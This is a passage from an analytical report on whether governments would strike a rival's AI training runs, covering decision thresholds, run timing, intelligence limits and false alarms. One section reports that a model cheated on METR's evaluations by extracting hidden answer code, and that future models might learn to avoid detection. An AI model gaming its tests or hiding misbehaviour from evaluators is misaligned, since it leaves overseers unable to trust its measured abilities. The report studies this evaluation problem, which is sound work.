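If C rises to 50 and q stays at 0.8, the threshold is 1.25. Since h is a probability and can't exceed 1, no value of h would justify an immediate strike. On average the strike would avert 0.8 × 60 = 48, less than its cost of 50. The government might still strike later if it learned for certain that the run was dangerous, because the strike would then avert 60 at a cost of 50.

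The doubts that Patell and Guest describe can make q low. A government worried only about domination might think there is a 70 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that, if it is, this run will provide it, and a 70 percent chance that the rival would then abuse it. These multiply to a q of about 0.34. With C back at 20, h would have to exceed roughly 0.96 for striking without waiting to make sense.

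Evidence could change that quickly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which reduces the risk of preventive war. They think a state would be much more likely to risk war if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Such evidence would raise q and might appear only when little time remained.

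### What information is worth

If the window can't close, the benefit of waiting is C(1 − q), the expected cost of striking a harmless target. At q = 0.5 this is 10, and at q = 0.8 it is 4. Waiting has this value only if what the government learns could change its decision to strike.

Economists see the same trade-off in investment, where a firm that can't undo a purchase and expects to know more soon often does better to wait. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines how a race erodes the advantage of waiting. In Tan's model, two states decide when to deploy an advanced AI system that might cause a catastrophe for both of them, and the first to deploy it safely takes the whole prize. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deployment costs 10, has an even chance of going safely, and does 100 of damage to each state if it goes wrong. A state that counts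 the possible damage gains from deploying only if the prize is worth more than 120. But a state that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it goes first, so it ignores the 100 and deploys for any prize above 20.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that a state that holds back does nothing to reduce the danger. If its restraint persuaded the rival to wait too, the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

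The prospect of catastrophe also matters to a government considering a strike, because striking might prevent it. If L doubles from 100 to 200 in the strike-or-wait model, the threshold at q = 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Fear of a disaster that would hurt everyone can therefore make an attack more attractive. Fear of war has the opposite effect, because the damage from war is part of C. Tan finds the same in a comparison with a nuclear standoff, where a more destructive war makes a first strike harder to justify.

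### When a late strike still helps

The rule so far treats a missed window as a total loss. But a strike after training can still slow the rival down, because the rival needs compute to run its finished model. Let r' be the share of L that such a strike averts. If r'L is greater than C, a government that missed the window would strike anyway, and the delay costs it only the difference between an early strike and a late one. The rule becomes:

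h > C(1 − q) / [q(r − r')L]

The table gives the threshold that h must exceed before an immediate strike is the better choice. Suppose a late strike averts 40 percent of the loss and an early one 60 percent, with C = 20. At q = 0.5 the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1, so the government would do no worse by waiting even if the window were certain to close, and the pressure to strike early disappears. At q = 0.8 the threshold rises only from 0.125 to 0.25.

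| Probability that the run is dangerous (q) | C = 20, late strike useless | C = 20, late strike averts 40% | C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.75 | Never | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Never | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Never |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | Never |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The last column is the same with or without the late option, since nobody would pay 50 to avert 40.

Katzke and Futerman in effect set r' to zero, because they assume an AI so powerful that nobody could act against its owner once it existed. If the rival needs millions of copies of the AI to do any harm, r' may be nearly as large as r. Two governments with the same intelligence and weapons could therefore disagree about how urgent a strike is.

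### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation uses the same cost of a strike, C, throughout, but that cost may change over time. If waiting let the rival improve its defences and weapons, so that a later strike cost 30 instead of 20, the first threshold at q = 0.5 would fall from 0.5 to one-third. Waiting could also lower the cost, because clear evidence of danger might persuade other governments to support the strike or the rival not to retaliate. If C fell to 10, the threshold would rise to 0.6.

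Once one state has finished its AI model, the two sides may stand to lose very different amounts by striking. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) judges the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms, but considers a state more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One possible reason is that the first state to finish could use its AI to protect itself against retaliation, and so would lose less by striking.

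The calculation also treats C and r as independent, although a more effective strike would normally be larger and more dangerous. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, a government might have to choose between a small strike that averts little and an effective one that does more harm than it prevents.

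The rule leaves out bargaining. At q = 0.5 and h = 0.6, if a late strike would be useless, waiting costs 42 and striking costs 40, so under the rule the government should strike. If waiting also offered a 10 percent chance of a deal that removed the danger, its cost would fall to 37.8 and the government should wait. The developer has a reason to offer such a deal, because doing so might prevent an attack. Fearon notes that European states which gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, to reduce the incentive for preventive war against them. But a developer could also use talks to gain time. If the talks raised h above about 0.72, striking would again be the better choice.

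Even without a deal, a developer that expects an attack may hurry, hide its work or strike first, so h depends partly on what it thinks its opponent will do. Powell shows how this can link preventive war to pre-emptive war. If attacking first brings a large advantage, a state that waits gives that advantage to its rival, so the decision to wait itself shifts the balance of power. A fuller analysis would have to solve for both sides' decisions together. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) takes this approach, treating the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions.

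Finally, waiting might not reveal the truth. If there is only an even chance that it does, and the government otherwise remains as uncertain as before, the first threshold at q = 0.5 falls from 0.5 to one-third, because the government runs the same risk for less information. If the government learned nothing by waiting, any chance of missing the window would favour an immediate strike, provided that striking was better on average than not striking.

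So better intelligence can reduce the pressure to strike even before it is collected, as long as the government expects it to arrive in time. Misplaced confidence can increase that pressure. If the evidence supports a q of 0.5 but officials are convinced that it is 0.8, they will strike at h = 0.3, at an expected cost of 40, when the correct figure would have favored waiting, at an expected cost of 36.

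## How much time would a government have, and is there a single deadline?

The strike-or-wait rule depends heavily on h, the chance that the window closes before a government learns whether a run is dangerous. To estimate h, the government has to know how long the run will last, when good evidence will reach it, and how many weeks its own analysts, politicians and armed forces will need. Public data on the length of runs are decent, but estimating the other two involves a lot of guesswork.

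### How long a frontier run lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its day, and found that training times grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch argues that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money. On current trends, it expects training runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent range of August 2025 to September 2029.

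The limit exists because starting early has a cost. A developer that begins a run is largely committed to the chips and methods it has that day, while a competitor that waits gets better ones. Epoch estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35 times. Together these make a day of training worth about 4.05 times as much if the run starts a year later. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts T years beforehand. In a simple version of the argument, the result is proportional to

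T × 4.05^(−T)

The first factor rises as training gets longer, and the second falls as the technology gets older. Their product is largest when T = 1/ln(4.05), where ln is the natural logarithm. That gives 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's median estimate.

The trend that gives a run of 8.6 months in May 2027 gives about six months in May 2026 and a little over four in May 2025, though any particular run could be far from these figures. The six-month figure fits one outside guess about GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The tracker page *GPT 6* puts the start of training at about January 2026 and the end of pre-training at about July, both its own estimates.

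Runs could also become shorter. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that methods improved ninefold a year, the best run length would fall to 4.8 months. A developer whose AI was speeding up its research would then have good reason to use shorter runs, and its rivals would have less time to act at the stage they feared most.

### When the run and its danger become noticeable

Outsiders generally don't see a run begin. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that both dates come only from Anthropic's own documents. Even the company's home government may depend on what developers choose to tell it. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)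 quoted a White House official as saying that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. A foreign government would need spies or other sources, and might not learn of the run until weeks or months after it started.

The danger can take much longer to show. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Roughly, this meant that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and the release began two days later. If the tracker is right that training started in January, OpenAI recognised the possible danger about seven months later, 27 days before release. It slowed parts of Astra's development in those weeks, so the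 original schedule might have left even less time.

OpenAI could test the model whenever it liked, which no foreign government could do. But there may have been earlier warning signs that OpenAI didn't publish. Skill at cyberattacks is also much narrower than the ability to dominate other states, so this single case supports only limited conclusions.

A public launch comes too late to serve as a warning. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, so a rival that waited for the launch would have been about four months late.

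### From first evidence to a possible strike

OpenAI took 25 days to get from a suspicion about Astra to a firm conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took longer to investigate a broader question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and staff, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. It published its findings on 5 November, 85 days after it began. A foreign intelligence agency would have worse access than OpenAI or METR had.

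The table applies these two assessment times to a 180-day run. The dates of the first strong evidence and the times for consultation and military preparation are guesses.

| | Early evidence, plans ready | Early evidence, no plans | Late evidence, plans ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strong evidence | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 150 |
| Assessment | 25 days | 85 days | 25 days |
| Consultation with ministers and allies | 7 days | 30 days | 7 days |
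| Military preparation | 7 days | 30 days | 7 days |
| Earliest strike | Day 99 | Day 205 | Day 189 |
| Time left in the run | 81 days | None (25 days late) | None (9 days late) |

So for the same run, h could be near 0 for one government and near 1 for another.

The government in the last column could still strike in time, on day 170, if it finished its assessment in 6 days instead of 25. But a strike that destroyed two-thirds of the rival's compute would delay the run by only 20 days if the rival had an up-to-date checkpoint elsewhere. To gain those 20 days, the government would be taking a much bigger risk of attacking a harmless run.

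A longer run helps only if the evidence comes early. If this run lasted 260 days, the government with no plans would have 55 days to spare. But if evidence always emerged 30 days before the end, roughly as it did before Astra's release, the government in the last column would be 9 days late however long the run was.

The steps can overlap. If the unprepared government consulted its allies and readied its forces while analysts were still working, it could act on day 145, with 35 days left. Some preparation can happen years ahead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, recommends a scenario exercise in which American officials would work out in what circumstances and how they might block a Chinese attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. Delaney writes that a supporter of MAIM might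 want contingency war plans, among other measures, because leaders could suddenly decide to halt a rival's project. Such plans would give leaders more time to assess the evidence, but could also make an attack easier to order.

### How assessments age

By the time a government acts on its analysts' assessment, the rival may have a better system than the one they described. A common measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, counted by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon of new models doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. With a doubling time of four months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.4, during a two-month assessment. If the analysts began with a system that could handle ten-hour tasks, its successor could handle fourteen-hour tasks by the time they reported. Over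 METR's 85 days at Anthropic, the factor would be about 1.6.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* found faster growth of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Its author guessed that progress would slow in 2026 and 2027. If the doubling time rose to seven months, the length of tasks a model can do would grow by a factor of only about 1.2 during a two-month assessment. A model that can do tasks 1.4 times as long isn't necessarily 1.4 times as dangerous. Growth is also uneven, because a developer's abilities jump whenever it finishes a new model.

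Published assessments do lag by about this much. METR's *Featured Research* lists a report on frontier risks in February and March 2026 that came out on 19 May, seven weeks after the period ended. A first assessment can also be wrong. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risks of automated research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. A government that had relied on the February version would not have learned of its weaknesses for more than two months.

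Anthropic's systems changed while METR was studying them. Of three unreleased models, one finished training in July, another in August or September, and the last in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that speed, a two-month-old assessment misses as much progress as a four-month-old one did before.

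That estimate is very uncertain, and METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but that share is also very uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence.

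Estimates of this acceleration rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 in about six weeks, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR explained that its figure was higher than the previous one because it had included unreleased models, so much of the progress had already happened out of public view. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its public products would have underestimated both its best model and how fast it was progressing.

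In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that, by its own measure, its Claude models led less than 1 percent of its AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Suppose a foreign government had treated this share as a warning sign and set its limit at 10 percent. The share would have passed 10 percent between February and August, and the government might not have known until it was well above 20. If the share rose by the same number of percentage points each month, a two-month-old figure would be about 8 points too low. If it grew by the same proportion each month, it would nearly triple in two months.

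The measure has serious limits. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and "leads" means leading under human supervision. In METR's investigation, staff said that AI was still contributing to research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously. So the 26 percent doesn't mean that Claude was independently doing a quarter of the work to build its successor, but it suggests that the use of AI in research can change a lot between government reviews.

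### Why completion is blurred

All of these estimates depend on a run having a last day, but developers often keep improving a model after pre-training ends. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training, which brought better returns. A government that had used the end of pre-training as its deadline would have been tracking the wrong stage. Once pre-training is over, a developer can copy the weights to another site and continue there with reinforcement learning.

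Training for one version can also overlap with the release of another. OpenAI held back some large reinforcement-learning runs for "future versions of Astra" and restarted a large run on 28 August, less than a week before it began releasing Astra itself. A strike on 30 August would have been too late to prevent the September release, though it might have delayed a later version. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed on 17 November, as one of eight models that four companies released within ten days. Two of the eight, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Product names therefore don't reliably show how many runs there have been or which one matters.

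Finished models also help to make the next ones. Anthropic says that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to set speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, another name for an intelligence recursion. Such rules would be unnecessary if the models were useless for AI research. The relevant event for a worried rival may therefore be a change in how the developer uses its models, which could happen between training runs.

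This leaves a government with a succession of deadlines. Each time the developer copies a finished model, one window closes, but a strike could still delay the next model. Suppose the developer finishes six models in turn, and each has a 5 percent chance of being the one after which a strike no longer helps, provided no earlier model was. Waiting for one more model then has an h of 5 percent. In the strike-or-wait model, the threshold for an immediate strike was 12.5 percent even when the government was 80 percent sure of the danger, so 5 percent is too low to justify one. But the chance of missing the window over all six models is about 26 percent. A government that judged each step separately could keep waiting and end up taking a total risk it would have refused at the start. By then it would also have seen up to six models, and should know much more about whether the danger was real.

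### The case that no single moment is decisive

Mazarr expects superintelligence to come unevenly, through "a thousand incremental steps", and doubts that any one model will be decisive. In fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, causes interact in such complicated and unpredictable ways that much more intelligence may bring only modest gains. Many real gains will take years to matter, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the products. He also thinks that today's language models won't be enough, so developers will need new methods and new combinations of hardware. These would probably mature at different times, making progress even more uneven.

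CNAS argues that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a cost competitive with other ways of getting them, and would sometimes fail. It divides the competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. But it warns that the phases could blur together if nobody can identify when AGI arrives.

If this is right, a government would not face the single deadline that the closing-window argument assumes. A government that failed to stop one model could still catch up, strengthen its defences or respond to the next one. Mazarr thinks the more likely danger is a long series of separate harms, such as an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, a terrorist's attempt to make a pathogen, or an AI system that escapes control. Perhaps few of the deliberate attacks would come from another great power, and bombing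 a rival's data centers would do little about most of them.

He finds some support in the fact that neither the United States nor China seemed to expect a moment of strategic defeat when he wrote. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports on China suggested that its experts saw a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

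METR's later findings don't settle the question. A doubled pace is compatible with gradualism, since it means that small steps are coming faster. The estimate is also based on an index of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate improvement in the messier work where Mazarr expects AI to struggle. But METR also says that automating more research could speed up progress further, and that it saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion.

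When a rival advances in small steps, it is also hard to justify a strike at any particular step, even if their sum is dangerous. Delaney notes that the United States could use salami tactics, adding a little computing capacity and making each run slightly larger, so that China never saw a clear reason to intervene. Even the most obvious red line, AI that improves itself, is a matter of degree. An official who proposed a strike when the AI-led share of research reached 26 percent would have to explain why 24 percent had been acceptable.

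### How a gradual advance could still create a deadline

One reply to the gradualists is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer is six months ahead of another, and that its research speeds up tenfold once AI takes it over. Six months later, the follower reaches the same point and speeds up too. It is still only six months behind on the calendar, but the leader is now ahead by what would have been five years of progress at the old pace. At the twofold speed that METR estimates for Anthropic, the lead would be only one year of progress.

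StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. At an ordinary pace of progress, such a lead is tolerable. The example shows why it might not stay tolerable, and why a government could reasonably fear the start of automated research more than the completion of any one model. The government would then have a deadline of sorts, set by the rate of progress and harder to date than the end of a run.

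The leader also couldn't easily slow down enough to reassure everyone. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland concludes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that international coordination is likely to be necessary.

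A gradualist can accept the arithmetic and still object that five years of progress in AI research doesn't mean five years of progress in missiles or factories. The main disagreement is probably over how much of its lead the leader can turn into usable power before the follower catches up, and nobody has observed a case that would resolve it.

The time available also depends on the speed of an explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give an intelligence recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, while David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, suggests it could take days to weeks. The best-prepared government in the table needed 39 days between the first strong evidence and a strike, which would be too slow for a two-week recursion but would leave plenty of time in a year-long one. Delaney notes that if progress is slow enough, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage.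 A strike to beat a deadline therefore makes sense only at intermediate speeds, where the lead grows large but the rival still has time to notice and respond. Delaney's estimate of months to years falls in that range.

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and rivals appear reluctant to test the limit. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO member to shoot, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. Hendrycks and Khoja do think some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful. They prefer to use an intelligence recursion as the threshold and clarify the details through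 regular talks between governments.

The argument is fairly persuasive about the developer, which may well slow down if it can't tell how far it can safely go. It is less helpful for deciding when the government should carry out its threat. NATO can let one doubtful incursion pass and respond to the next, but a government that lets a doubtful training run pass may not get another chance to act.

Leaders might also act on a deadline that doesn't exist, because a dated forecast can make them believe in one. Mazarr accepts that risk, but he thinks most leaders will see that AI development is gradual and stay calm. By late 2026 that was less certain, at least in American policy circles. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report growing fears that recursive self-improvement could arrive as soon as the summer of 2027, depending on who one asks. They also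 describe a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that adds such self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. The bill regulates domestic AI, so it isn't evidence that anyone plans to attack a foreign project.

Scepticism can also shorten the time available. Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Those who doubt it have little reason to consider a strike. If they are wrong, they may change their minds only when the evidence is overwhelming, and by then the American run could be nearly over.

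## How well could a government know what its rival is training?

A government with strong evidence by the second month of a six-month training run has time to check it before acting. But it isn't obvious what such evidence would look like. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a rival's buildings and chips, but much less about what the chips are computing, which is what a decision to strike mostly depends on.

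### What outsiders can see

Large AI data centers are hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding them with commercial satellite images, building permits and company announcements. AI chips give off so much heat that most sites have rows of cooling units on the roof or around the building. Most also have backup generators and a substation. Images taken over time show when builders clear the land, put on the roofs and finish the work.

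The researchers can also estimate a site's size from its cooling units. They use details such as the number and size of the fans to work out how much heat the units can remove, then use that to estimate how much power the computers use. For one Google building in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Dividing the computers' power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. For example, a building that supplies 100 megawatts to its computers holds about 57,000 chips if each chip draws 1 kilowatt and the equipment around the chips adds another 74 percent. Purchases help to identify the type of chip, since Epoch assumes that a company installs chips about three months after buying them.

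These estimates can be wrong. Epoch's cooling model at first gave an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside. Coverage is improving quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an estimate that Epoch's database covered 15 percent of the world's AI compute in November 2025. A year later, Epoch put the share at 45 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent.

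Private companies can also buy this kind of information from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells a model that relies on satellite images, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An intelligence agency could add better satellites, intercepted messages and informants. But most of the sites in Epoch's database are American, and an American agency studying China would probably find fewer useful permits online.

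### What outsiders mostly can't see

Developers may use the same data center to experiment on, train and run models, as Epoch AI points out. They also rent compute from other companies, often under secret terms, so Epoch sometimes can't tell who is using a data center or how much of it they use. Even a perfect count of the chips would therefore give only a rough upper limit on the size of a training run.

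The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, lists what companies would have to disclose before outsiders could understand how far they have automated AI research. The list includes how each company divides its compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers, how much its algorithms have improved, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. American law requires companies to disclose very little of this, so a foreign government would have to steal most of it.

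The biggest unknown is what the finished model will be able to do. Even the developer can only forecast this, and it largely determines q, the probability that the run is dangerous. How far the run has progressed matters more for timing. Suppose a government knows that a run will last 180 days but can only place its start within a 60-day window, so the end date is equally uncertain. To be certain of acting in time, the government must plan for the earliest possible end date, and may lose up to 60 days in which it could have learned more.

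Near the end of a run, a lot depends on where the developer keeps its checkpoints. In the earlier example of a 90-day run, each day the attacker waited shortened the delay by two days if the developer had up-to-date copies elsewhere and lengthened it by one day if it had none. Let p be the probability that there are none. The expected change in the delay for each day of waiting is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

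This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. Satellite images can't show a file transfer, so a government without a source inside the company would rarely be that confident. If only the delay mattered, the government would do better to strike early, but that is when it knows least about whether the run is dangerous.

### Arnold's objection and the MAIM reply

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that MAIM depends on observation that neither the United States nor China can do reliably. In one of his hypothetical examples, American officials notice China stockpiling advanced chips and activate their sabotage plans, but China was only preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. In another, American spies overlook a powerful new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first.

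He gives four reasons to expect such errors. Chips and data centers are an unreliable measure of progress, because better algorithms, architectures or ways of learning from data may matter just as much. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. Spies would also have to watch at least a dozen American labs that are developing frontier models, many of them at several sites. And espionage can cause a crisis, because a spy monitoring a project may look just like one stealing from it.

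His evidence about algorithms is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its developers needed much less computing infrastructure than American companies had used for their frontier models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. R1 shows that a government can badly underestimate a developer by counting its chips. But R1 only roughly matched the best American models of the time, so it doesn't show that a rival could build a decisive model undetected.

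The number of labs may also matter less than he thinks. If only the largest sites can train a decisive model, a government can concentrate on those. But his point about espionage looks stronger now than when he made it. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first, so Chinese officials would have good reason to assume the worst about any American spy they caught. IFP wants American agencies to help AI companies mislead industrial spies. False information meant for those spies could also deceive a government deciding whether it needs to attack.

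Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that without MAIM, frightened governments would have the same poor information and might attack earlier and with less warning. MAIM would at least give them graduated responses, regular talks about thresholds and eventually inspections of data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage gives governments a strong reason to set up inspections quickly, which they would otherwise be unlikely to do.

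The fear would exist anyway, but a threat deters a developer only if the developer believes that crossing the line makes an attack much more likely. Suppose a rival attacks whenever it sees a certain indicator, which appears in 80 percent of dangerous projects and 20 percent of harmless ones. Keeping the project harmless then lowers the developer's risk of attack by 60 percentage points. If worse intelligence raised the second figure to 60 percent, keeping the project harmless would lower the risk by only 20 points. Poor intelligence therefore weakens MAIM in particular, as well as making any race more dangerous.

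Inspections don't help much yet. Arnold objected that the verification tools MAIM would rely on did not exist. A year later, IFP was still recommending that the American government and industry develop prototypes and build a first fully verifiable data center. For now, Arnold has the stronger argument about what governments can see. Hendrycks and Khoja may still be right that a race without MAIM would be worse, but that depends on whether governments would plan to sabotage each other without MAIM.

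### What evaluators learn with direct access

Even a perfectly placed spy might not be able to tell how capable a model was. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access that no foreign government could expect. METR could run the finished model as often as it needed and read the raw reasoning the model wrote before answering. OpenAI also gave METR background information and the results of other tests.

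When METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

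Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the low estimate to the score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the high one to nearly seven working weeks. If time horizons double every four months, the two estimates are about 18 months of progress apart. Estimates are also uncertain for reasons other than cheating. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

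METR didn't consider any of its figures for Sol robust. It still concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This approach seems reasonable for an ordinary new model, but a government that feared a sudden leap couldn't rely on the trend to rule one out.

Good behaviour in tests may not be reassuring. METR says it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A government assessing a rival's run would also have to judge a model that didn't exist yet, probably from stolen fragments of the developer's tests.

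Experts who study the same companies also disagree about the overall pace of progress. In August 2026, IFP noted that Anthropic's tests suggested its Mythos models had set a faster trend, while Epoch's independent tests showed no recent speedup. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace, drawing on unreleased models that Epoch had no access to.

### How often an alarm would be right

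Even a fairly accurate indicator of dangerous training runs can give mostly false alarms if such runs are rare. Suppose 10 percent of large training runs are dangerous, and an indicator, perhaps a sudden shift of chips from serving customers to training, appears in 80 percent of dangerous runs and 20 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100 large runs, the indicator would appear in 8 dangerous ones and 18 harmless ones, so about 69 percent of its alarms would be false.

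Out of 1,000 runs, 100 are dangerous and 900 harmless. The indicator appears in 80 of the dangerous runs and 180 of the harmless ones, for a total of 260 alarms. A run that sets off an alarm therefore has an 80/260, or about 31 percent, chance of being dangerous.

A second alarm helps a lot if it is independent, meaning that harmless runs that trigger one indicator are no more likely than other harmless runs to trigger the second. Of the 80 dangerous runs that trigger the first indicator, 64 would also trigger the second, as would 36 of the 180 harmless ones. The probability of danger is then 64 percent. This assumes a starting probability of 10 percent, and nobody knows whether that is right. The table shows how much the result depends on it.

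| Share of runs that are dangerous | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 25% | 57% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% |
| 30% | 63% | 87% | 96% |

No developer is known to have trained a model that could dominate or destroy other states, so there are no past cases from which to estimate either the starting figure or the indicator's accuracy. American officials might reasonably choose a low starting figure for China. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it isn't the guiding goal for Chinese developers, as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

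Real indicators are rarely independent. Chip purchases and power use both rise when a company builds a data center, whatever it plans to do there, and two intelligence reports may come from the same informant. Suppose there is an even chance that the second indicator just repeats the first. Among runs that have already set off the first indicator, the second would then appear in 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 60 percent of the harmless ones. Together, the two indicators would imply only a 40 percent chance of danger.

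A developer's secrecy is weak evidence too. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardened its AI sites and ignored repeated warnings and demands for transparency, this would be ample proof of its belligerent intentions. But a government might also refuse inspections because it feared theft. If a project had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and 90 percent of governments with dangerous projects and 60 percent of those with harmless ones would refuse inspections, a refusal would raise that chance to only about 14 percent.

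False alarms also become more likely as a government watches more runs. If it watched a dozen harmless runs, it would have a 93 percent chance of at least one alarm, and a 39 percent chance that at least one run would set off two independent alarms. If it attacked only after two alarms, it would hit 4 percent of harmless projects instead of 20 percent, and 64 percent of dangerous ones instead of 80 percent. Under either rule, a developer would lower its risk of attack by 60 percentage points by keeping its project harmless, so the stricter rule would deter just as well with a fifth as many mistaken attacks. But it would miss more dangerous runs, and a second alarm takes time to obtain. A government whose first evidence came late in the run probably couldn't wait for a second alarm, and the first report might be out of date by the time the second arrived.

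### Mistaken strikes and missed ones

The two possible errors have different costs. A mistaken strike costs C, the price of retaliation and a possible wider war, and brings nothing in return. A missed strike costs the damage that it would have averted, minus the C that the government would have paid to carry it out. If the window is about to close, the government should strike only if the probability of danger is above:

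cost of a mistaken strike / (cost of a mistaken strike + cost of a missed strike)

With the numbers from the strike-or-wait model, a mistaken strike means a loss of 20, and failing to strike a dangerous run means an extra loss of 60 − 20 = 40. The probability of danger therefore has to exceed one-third for a strike to be the better choice. A single alarm raises it to 31 percent, just short of that threshold. The next table shows how the requirement changes with the assumptions, again starting from a 10 percent chance of danger.

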